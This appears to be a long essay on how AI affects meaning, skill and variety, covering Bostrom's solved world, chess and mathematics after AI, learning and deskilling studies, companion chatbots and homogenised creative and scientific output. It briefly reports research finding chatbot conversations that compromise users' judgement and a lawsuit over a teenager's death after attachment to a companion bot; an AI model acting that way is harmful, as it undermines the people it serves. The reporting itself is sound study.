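Suits saw that people might not be satisfied. Near the end of the book, his hero, the Grasshopper, has a vision of utopians who can't bear the thought that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that people build better houses than computers do and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and they eventually ban the computers.

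### Bostrom's solved world

Suits's utopians have to practise to play well. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines technology that could remove even this need. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people also lose the practical reasons for most of what they do in their free time. Under shallow redundancy, a woman without a job still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Greek. Under deep redundancy, a drug keeps her fit, a device puts Greek into her brain, and a robot brings up her children more patiently than she could. The imagined town is closer to shallow redundancy, because its residents keep their skills only by practising them.

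Bostrom thinks several kinds of value could survive even in the deep case. One is pleasure, which technology might make far greater than anything people feel now. Another is the quality of experience, as when someone takes in a beautiful landscape or an important truth. People could also do things for their own sake and adopt artificial purposes, such as the goals of games. They would still belong to families, friendships and traditions that give them reasons to do some things in person.

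Pleasure alone adds little meaning in Wolf's sense, as the example of the drugged Sisyphus shows. Rich experience may add more, at least if attending closely to a landscape counts as active engagement. Artificial purposes preserve the same goods that games do.

Ties to other people seem to offer more, because they can create needs that a machine can't meet. If a dying woman asks her grandson to look after her garden himself and he promises to, a robot can't keep that promise for him, however well it gardens. The garden matters to her partly because he will tend it. This is an exception to the third premise of the argument from being needed. But it depends on people continuing to ask such things of one another, and a family that has used robots for three generations might not think to ask.

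Even so, nothing on Bostrom's list restores the purpose of a firefighter, whose work matters because people would otherwise burn. This could be a serious loss for someone who has spent her life in that job. But if she wanted fires to continue so that she could keep her purpose, she would have lost sight of why the job was worth doing.

### Chess after the engines

Chess players have faced this problem for longer than almost anyone. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and no human player now has a realistic chance against the best programs. Even so, the website Chess.com grew from one million members in 2010 to ten million in 2014 and more than 225 million by September 2025, according to its *Chess Stats* page. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that the site's members played 23,035,551 games against one another on 17 February 2026.

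The membership figures partly reflect the spread of the internet, and some accounts must belong to people who no longer play. The figures also don't show how popular chess would have become without engines. But people did not give up the game once machines could beat them. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that players now train with engines, use them to re-examine old theories of the game, and look for weaknesses in programs that are otherwise invincible.

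This is good evidence that the goods MacIntyre describes can survive the arrival of superior machines. It is much weaker evidence about useful work, because nobody ever depended on a chess move as patients depend on a nurse. Players also respond differently. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, explaining that even if he became the number one, he would not be at the top. Most players never had a chance of being the best, so they did not lose that chance to machines.

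Human chess also survives because players agree not to use engines during games, and everyone understands that secretly consulting one is cheating.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because people want its results as well as the pleasure of working them out. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis (DeepTech, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026). The work took about six weeks and settled the original Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. A computer has checked it, but mathematicians have not yet had time to understand how it works.

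A survey from just before this shows how people entering the profession already felt. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in late October 2026. They gathered answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports these figures:

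| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes that the survey was voluntary and its sample was not representative. Unhappy people may have been more likely to respond. The answers also record feelings and expectations, which may change. While 81% had considered changing their plans, only 8% had already decided to. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than twenty mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, from incoming graduate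 students to prominent professors. The reporter was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

The survey also mixes the loss of meaning with the fear of unemployment. One respondent asked whether a university would rather pay $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. Someone who expects universities to choose the AI has good reason to feel discouraged, even if she finds mathematics as meaningful as ever.

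One question comes closer to separating the two. Some senior mathematicians suggest that people could specialise in "proof digestion", turning machine proofs into explanations that people can follow. According to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do only this. Many seem to have been rejecting the work itself, though money may explain some of their answers, since respondents doubted anyone would fund such work for long and expected AI to take it over too.

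This is puzzling at first, because the respondents chose mathematics mainly to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third. A machine's proof can be beautiful, and people can learn from studying it. One respondent compared such a proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can cross, but a person who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be where it is. If that is right, the understanding these mathematicians want comes largely from struggling to find a proof, and reading one is a poor substitute.

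They could still struggle if they wanted to, like Suits's scientist who refuses to look up the answer. But it is harder to keep AI out of mathematics than out of chess. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and everyone agreed to tackle it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by an AI system. The visitor had broken a promise, but the theorem was still true, whereas a chess result obtained this way would have been thrown out as cheating. A community that wants to know whether theorems are true will find it hard to ignore a proof because an AI wrote it.

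Some people care most about being the first to know something. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, the essayist kirwinhampshire wonders whether there is something evil in denying all future mathematicians the experience of discovery. A student can still discover a proof for herself, as schoolchildren sometimes do with old theorems, and may be just as excited. But she can't be the first to find it, whatever her attitude.

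Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), treats the future of mathematics and the future of mathematicians as separate questions. If only the discovery of truths matters, mathematics could flourish without mathematicians. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, objects that by this standard society would divide its resources for mathematics among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how many truths each could produce. He holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. A definition can't settle what is worth funding, but the idea behind this one resembles MacIntyre's view that a practice includes the people who take part in it and what it does for them.

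Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, hope that mathematicians will give up their "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved a theorem first. They want the profession to value understanding, judgement and communication instead, and to hire people for their talks, discussion and mentoring as well as their papers. This would protect much of what the survey's respondents say they love. It offers less to those who love hunting for proofs, and it still requires someone to pay the mathematicians. According to an essay in Boston Review, the Abel Prize winner Pierre Deligne chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". People are still free to play when AI can do mathematics, but they may find it harder to earn a living by it. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sees a chance that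 human expertise in the subject will disappear altogether.

### Whether other people would lose as much

Romero thinks what is happening to mathematicians will happen to everyone else. He doubts that games and long walks would satisfy people who have built their lives around intellectual work. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, responds to such worries by arguing that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many people enjoy their coworkers' company but find the work tedious, and he suggests that a much improved version of village life could give them company without the tedium. He expects some meanings to fade and new ones to replace them, as has always happened, and thinks life might become more meaningful overall.

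These two views conflict less than they seem to. Mathematicians clearly belong to Chapman's minority, so we can learn little from their unhappiness about what a warehouse worker would lose. But Chapman's village also closely resembles the imagined town. In most real villages, neighbours needed one another at harvest time or when a child was ill, and he has to assume that what people valued about village life didn't depend on this need. He may be right, but people who have only known friendships at work, where colleagues rely on one another, may not be able to tell in advance.

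In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that ordinary jobs matter more than Chapman allows, because they give people status, belonging and some control over their lives. She argues that even curing disease would not be worth a permanent loss of purpose for most of humanity, though someone with cancer might reasonably disagree. Her evidence includes an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI, and a poll in which Americans strongly preferred new, well-paid jobs to direct income support from the government. The poll suggests that people want more from work than money, although some may have chosen jobs because they thought wages would be more secure than support a government can stop paying.

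## What delegating thought and companionship to AI does to people

When people ask a chatbot to write a condolence letter, or tell it about their day instead of calling their sister, they do so by choice, whereas workers seldom get to decide whether a machine takes their job. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) argue that such choices can take away part of people's flourishing, however good the results are. They think we can't outsource reason, creativity, relationships, meaning and joy, among other things, "without also ultimately giving up on the good life".

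1. Reasoning, relating to other people and finding meaning are parts of flourishing, and not only ways of getting it.
2. A person has these parts only if she reasons, relates and finds meaning herself.
3. So if she hands them over to a machine, she gives up part of her flourishing, even if the machine does them as well as she would.

The second premise is hard to deny. If Edith, who delegates everything, has a machine work out what she should think about an election, she hasn't worked it out herself. The argument depends mostly on the first premise and on which activities it covers.

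### Parts of a good life and means to it

Moore's distinction between a part and a means suggests testing an activity's value by taking it away while keeping the result the same. Suppose a woman wants to know how much tax she owes. If software gives her the right figure, she loses nothing of value by not working it out herself. Now suppose she wants to know whether to forgive her brother, and the software analyzes thirty years of family history and correctly tells her that she should. She has the right answer, but she hasn't come to terms with any of that history, and her brother might be hurt to learn how she reached it.

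A hedonist would reject this test, saying that if she feels just as reconciled, nothing is missing. A harder problem for VanderWeele and Teubner is that both cases involve reasoning, so the claim that reasoning is part of flourishing doesn't tell us which reasoning to keep. Similarly, conversation is part of a good marriage, but a couple can stop discussing whose turn it is to buy milk without making the marriage worse. In practice, VanderWeele and Teubner accept that we can delegate some reasoning, since they welcome AI that plans journeys or helps with statistics and civil engineering, which take a good deal of it. They describe the activities we should keep as distinctively human, but that description also fits tasks we could safely delegate, such as filling in a tax return.

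The argument seems strongest as a claim that a good life requires some minimum of one's own reasoning. Someone who reasons about nothing that matters to her has lost part of a good life, but she could delegate a great deal before reaching that point, and might use the time to think about better things. VanderWeele and Teubner go further and want users to consider, each time they use AI, how to keep their minds from weakening. They suggest that anyone unwilling to do this may be better off without AI altogether. That is a lot to ask for small tasks such as checking a train time. Ferdman calls it unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" now that AI is spreading so fast.

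They also warn that many of AI's benefits are instrumental, while many of its threats are to things that matter in themselves. But we can't weigh the benefits against the threats from that distinction alone. They approve of robotic surgery, which is only a means, but it leads to health, which they count as an end, and perhaps to another twenty years of reasoning and friendship.

"Outsourcing" also means something different for relationships. A machine that comforts Edith's friend takes Edith's place, whereas a companion chatbot takes the friend's. Edith still does her own confiding and joking with the chatbot, so the premise that she must do these things herself doesn't explain what is wrong. VanderWeele and Teubner must also claim that a real relationship involves affection and care on both sides, and that a chatbot has none to give. Many people would accept that present chatbots have none,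 but the objection wouldn't apply to a future machine that did care about Edith.

### Tasks, and activities that change the person

The philosopher Shannon Vallor draws the same distinction by examining the word "task". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objects to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's definition of superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, arguing that it assumes being human consists in completing tasks. A father playing well with his daughter isn't looking for the most efficient solution to anything. Vallor would happily give machines the tasks that drain people, such as tax forms, and the dangerous ones, such as cleaning up pollution.

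She writes at length that she thinks today's AI feels nothing, but her point about the father doesn't depend on that. It matters who does it, just as it matters who comforts Edith's friend.

An activity such as cooking can be a chore on a weekday and the point of the evening on a Saturday. Vallor takes some hope from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed in 1984 that people revived cooking as a creative and social practice after the microwave made it unnecessary. Perhaps people will do the same with activities that AI makes unnecessary. But the people who went back to cooking had eaten home-cooked food and could tell what microwaved meals lacked.

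The theologian Brian Boyd raises a similar worry in *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), the founding document of the nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He imagines a girl who has had an AI companion since birth and asks what need she will feel for human friends.

Boyd also asks the reader to imagine thanking a teacher for a deeply moving lecture, only to hear that ChatGPT wrote it. The lecture might be as good as any the teacher could have written, but preparing it himself would have made him more thoughtful and, over the years, a better teacher. This argument is about the good effect that doing the work has on the person who does it, which researchers can look for. It differs from the argument that thinking is part of flourishing.

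The document also describes someone who has benefited from AI. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, no longer has to rely on friends or strangers for every meal or snack because robots can deliver food, though she still goes out to eat with friends. ChatGPT writes math exercises in a format her screen reader can handle, which helped her pass required courses, and an app describes what is in front of her phone. In the terms used for Edith, these tools give her opportunities to use capacities she already had.

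Boyd welcomes all this but wonders whether a society that admires self-reliance is replacing kindness with dependable machines, which is also the worry about the imagined town. Simon would presumably answer that she was the one who had to wait for the kindness. Needing people may be good in a friendship, but it's less clear that it's good to need someone to fetch your lunch.

### Learning with AI

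If thinking for herself is part of a good life, a woman who stops doing it has lost that part, even if she could start again tomorrow and think as well as ever. Experiments can show whether she would still think as well, but they can't settle whether thinking for herself is part of a good life.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or a tutoring version to which teachers had given the solutions and common mistakes, and which offered hints instead of answers. The estimated scores out of 100 were:

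| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

The message that pupils most often sent the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues conclude that these pupils learned less mainly because they relied on it instead of practising. The pupils didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

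This is good evidence that pupils who get answers from a chatbot learn less in that lesson. It doesn't show that anyone's ability to think declined, since the exam covered material the pupils had only just practised, and nobody tested them months later. The experiment also took place in 2023. Current models usually give the right answer, but pupils are still tempted to ask for it instead of working it out. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

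A chatbot can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people working on mathematics problems. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who got no help improved by less than 2%. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Learners still had to use the hints to solve the problems.

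In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of research on AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for showing cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than students who use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Undergraduates in Brazil finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who mainly had AI draft their essays handed in better essays, but the advantage disappeared when they next wrote one unaided. College students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material, however, did better on later tests without AI, both in that study and in another American one.

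AI's effect on students may depend entirely on how they use it, though Walker and colleagues caution that the essay study doesn't prove this, because students who choose to have an essay written for them may differ in other ways from those who don't. Students often find learning with AI more enjoyable but don't learn more. In some studies, students kept their gains when researchers retested them three days to a week later, but this doesn't show whether the gains last longer. Nobody yet knows how learning with AI throughout childhood would affect people.

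### Losing a skill

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Unlike the pupils in Turkey, who were learning something new, these doctors had already mastered their work. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

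Late in 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months after. Scimex quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wasn't involved in the study, calling this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

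The comparison covers 1,443 patients, but it isn't a randomised trial. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had fallen by about 31%, though something else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas the doctors found, which are the more dangerous kind, did not measurably change.

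Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. The doctors may instead have come to rely on the machine to point things out and begun to look less carefully, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Patients could gain even if their doctors got worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose the AI is on for a fraction $p$ of examinations, and that it adds 8.1 points when it is on and costs 6.0 points when it is off. The average change is then

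$$8.1p - 6.0(1-p)$$

which is positive when $p$ is above about 0.43. The two figures come from different studies, so this is only a rough guide. But a hospital that left the AI on all the time might well have less skilled doctors and healthier patients. Whether the doctors would be worse off is a separate question, and it depends on whether spotting adenomas was an achievement they valued or just a task.

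VanderWeele and Teubner suggest that institutions could require people to show they can do a task themselves before they use AI to help with it. That might have protected the Turkish pupils, but it would not have helped the Polish doctors, who would have passed easily.

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction that helps in interpreting both studies. They separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as holding several things in mind or paying attention to one thing while ignoring another. People acquire skills by practising and lose them by stopping, so the researchers expect that handing a skill over entirely will weaken it. Basic abilities seem much harder to change. People who train on memory puzzles get better at those puzzles and little else, which suggests that basic abilities might not shrink much from disuse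 either.

That inference is reasonable but far from certain. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and that nobody knows whether using AI for years, especially from early childhood, would lower them. For now, the evidence supports the claim that people who stop practising a skill tend to get worse at it, which is narrower than VanderWeele and Teubner's claim about "weaker minds". Most of us can no longer do long division or find our way by the stars, and hardly anyone thinks we are flourishing less for it. Losing a skill matters more if we need the skill to run our own lives.

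### Judgement

Deciding how to live, what to believe and how to treat people is the clearest example of a skill that delegating to AI could weaken. Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* quotes Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", which happens if automated reasoning leaves people too few chances to practise moral and political reasoning. Like Aristotle, she thinks we acquire virtues by exercising them. If she is right, a woman who asks AI whether to forgive her brother may find the next such decision harder to make alone.

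There is little direct evidence about this, but The New Atlantis reports that Anthropic's researchers evaluated 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot, Claude, within one week in December 2025. They looked for "severe disempowerment", in which the chatbot shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so much that it fundamentally compromises her judgement. They found the potential for this in one of every few thousand conversations, and milder cases in about one in sixty.

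At those rates, the sample would contain several hundred severe cases and about 25,000 mild ones. Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. People also let friends, newspapers and horoscopes do their thinking for them, but no study of similar size has evaluated conversations with friends. The severe figure counts conversations where the researchers saw a potential for harm, so it doesn't show how many people then acted on something they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The data cover a single week, so they can't show whether anyone's judgement declined over time, which is Vallor's worry. The study covered only one company's product, and that company did the research.

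Boyd describes a case that such a count could easily miss. The writer Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness, found that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency by helping with work she was too tired to do. As she relied on it more, it learned to imitate her style, and she came to feel "as if a ghost with silky syntax had colonized my brain". A survey taken in the first month would have recorded a clear benefit. A few months later, she might have described the tool's effect on her very differently, although no single conversation had gone wrong.

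### Companionship

VanderWeele and Teubner object most strongly to companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or romantic partners. They cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried one. They accept that these chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while, but think the long-term effects are probably bad. They want companies to stop developing most or all of them. VanderWeele says the chatbots are so agreeable that they give people unrealistic expectations of real friends and partners, and that they take up time people could spend with each other.

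For the claim about long-term harm, they cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, through text or one of two kinds of voice, for conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. At first, voice seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among people who used it heavily. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, though less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people.

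People usually quote the last result, but it is the weakest. The researchers assigned each participant a version of the chatbot but didn't control how long they used it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is worse than having none. Four weeks is also too short to show what happens to friendships, which often survive longer gaps in contact.

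There is better evidence for short-term relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. The effect recurred over a week. Newer trials offer modest evidence of broader benefits. Walker and colleagues report that tools designed to support students' well-being, mostly tested at colleges and universities, produced some gains in resilience, feeling connected to others and social confidence, but had no effect on measures of depression, anxiety or stress. These tools weren't companions, so the results are little evidence of how a chatbot affects someone who regards it as her partner.

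Averages can also hide rare and terrible cases. Megan Garcia sued Character AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to one of its chatbots, took his own life. The parties settled before trial. If a danger of this kind affects one teenager in a hundred thousand, a study of a thousand adults would be very unlikely to detect it.

Companion chatbots are harder to dismiss because people aren't always good company. In one comparison that Boyd describes, evaluators rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. Boyd likens such sympathy to the plastic flowers that Alasdair MacIntyre saw as typical of large institutions. The flowers imitate a personal touch that nobody has to provide. In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger broadly agrees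 with Boyd, but appreciates that somebody designed a machine to show empathy, since people and institutions often don't. A frightened patient may reasonably prefer a kind answer from a machine to a curt one from a doctor. But the ratings only measure how the answers read and can't show whether anyone was concerned about the patient.

Research on loneliness has a similar limit. It measures how people feel, but a friendship also consists of what two people do for each other. If Ann has a bad day and talks to a chatbot instead of ringing Bob, a researcher who asks Ann may learn that she feels better. Nobody asks Bob, who would have liked to hear from her and perhaps to help. If Ann does this for a year, her loneliness score could stay low while the friendship fades. Researchers could find out more by asking her who would come if she were ill, and who would expect her to come if they were. The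 trials described here mostly measured feelings, dependence and time spent with others, so they can't show whether anybody relied on the participants.

Boyd retells a conversation between Celeste, who is 66 and twice divorced, and her adult son Ernie, who is troubled by her boyfriend Max, a ChatGPT bot. Celeste says she is happy, doesn't have to pick up Max's socks, and can turn him off when she doesn't want to deal with him. Ernie thinks people grow in love partly by disagreeing and finding a compromise. Celeste agrees that children still need to learn this, so she thinks they shouldn't have chatbots. But she is lonely, dating hasn't worked, and she considers Max perfect for her.

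Celeste would probably count as a success in a loneliness survey, and that might be correct. She has tried having a real partner twice, and may not be able to find another. But Max never needs anything from her. If it was good for the neighbours in the old town to rely on one another, then Celeste is missing something that Max can't supply by being more attentive. She may still get it from Ernie, who has doubts about the arrangement but accepts it because he loves her.

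## How gains for each person can be losses for all

Celeste's arrangement with Max mostly affects her and Ernie. The effects of other choices about AI add up when many people who never meet make them, and each person can gain while the group does worse.

In an invented example, ten writers each contribute a story to a magazine. Every story has a quality of 5, and no two share an idea. Suppose the value of the issue, $V$, is the quality of its stories, $q$, multiplied by the number of distinct ideas in it, $d$:

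$$V = q \times d = 5 \times 10 = 50$$

For the next issue, all ten writers use the same AI system. It raises every story to 6 but suggests similar plots to everyone, so the issue has only four distinct ideas. Its value is 6 × 4 = 24, less than half that of the previous issue, even though every writer has improved.

The total quality of the stories rises from 50 to 60, so the second issue is worse only if variety counts as a good. It can count for much less than it does here, though. If we replace $d$ with $d^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ ignores variety and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original formula, the second issue is worse whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.2. The result also depends on how far variety falls. With nine distinct ideas, the second issue would have been worth 54, more than the first.

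Variety is mainly good for readers. Someone who reads the whole issue may be bored by the third story about a ghost in a lighthouse, and someone who would have loved one of the missing ideas never encounters it. A value individualist can count these as losses to people other than the writers. Variety may also help people later on, and *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) defends it largely as a source of shared knowledge and innovation. The example doesn't depend on the further claim that a varied literature is an irreducibly social good.

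The writers can't easily solve the problem individually. If one of them gives up the AI and contributes a fifth idea, average quality falls to 5.9, but the issue's value rises by 5.5 to 29.5. However, the quality of her own story drops from 6 to 5, and her fee may drop too.

### Stories and metaphors

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had access to AI.

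To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They scored each story from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the average of the others in its group. Compared with unaided writing, the results were:

| Writers could ask for | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
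| One AI idea | 5.4% higher | 3.7% higher | 0.87 points higher |
| Up to five AI ideas | 8.1% higher | 9.0% higher | 0.72 points higher |

"Usefulness" here includes suitability for the audience and the chance of finding a publisher. The increases in similarity are small in absolute terms, but they equal roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. The AI helped the least inventive writers most and made little difference to the most inventive.

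The stories could be rated more novel even as they became more alike because each rater read only six, and could find a plot fresh without knowing how many others resembled it. The experiment doesn't show that the collection as a whole got worse. Under the magazine's formula, a 9% rise in quality would outweigh a fall in variety of up to about 8%, and there is no agreed way to convert embedding scores into a number of distinct ideas.

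Other researchers have found similar effects, including outside writing. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more similar ideas. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing contest in which people working without AI offered more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a study of 52,000 chess players by Riedl and Bogert, in which AI feedback improved people's play but led them towards similar openings. The narrower range of openings might not be a loss if the ones they gave up were bad.

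The narrowing isn't inevitable. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), finds that AI reduces the diversity of ideas in some settings, and *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests giving the AI a range of personas to counter this. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. They mainly show that diversity can fall, without establishing how often it does.

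Giving each of the ten writers a different AI system, instead of one they all share, might not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

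Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that used plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. An effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

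Neither team compared the models with people. The metaphor "time is a river" is at least as old as Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them, so didn't use them.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted to the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. The models' stories were consistently more similar to one another than the human stories were. Telling the models what to avoid and making their output more random did little to help. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success when they reworded requests, for instance by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea then made up about a third of the classifiable answers instead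 of nearly half. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so the two studies' results differ less than they seem to.

Both studies concern what models write by themselves. When people write with models, the result also depends on who does which part of the work, which is the subject of *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). A writer who brings her own plot and asks for help with the dialogue should be less likely to end up with the same story as everyone else.

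### Careers and topics in science

A loss of variety in science could harm people who never read a scientific paper. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods, and it found about 311,000.

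Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used embeddings to map papers and compared how much of the map batches of them covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think the main reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists to questions that are already well studied.

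This compares two kinds of paper, so it doesn't directly show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. If a biologist writes the paper she would have written anyway, plus two AI papers on a popular protein, biology covers at least as much ground as before. Science narrows only if AI work draws people away from other topics. The career rewards make that plausible, but the 4.63% doesn't measure it. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

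Not every scientist shares in the gains, either. Teams using AI had two junior scientists on average, compared with almost three in other teams. The juniors on these smaller teams may do very well, but others may not get a place at all.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) partly confirms the pattern with a different method. Among 227 million scholarly works in 46 fields, those that used AI concentrated on fewer topics and were cited more. In most fields, journals also retracted them more often. Both teams drew on the same database, OpenAlex, so this isn't a completely independent check.

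However, there is good evidence that AI can draw scientists towards neglected questions by supplying missing data. In July 2021, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. They have seen no sign so far of an increase in early drug development aimed at these proteins.

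*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Joshua Gans that may explain the difference. In the model, moderately capable AI makes work close to existing knowledge easier, so scientists do more of it. Once AI is capable enough, they pursue more novel research. Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' sample was far weaker than the systems that now prove theorems, so their result may not last.

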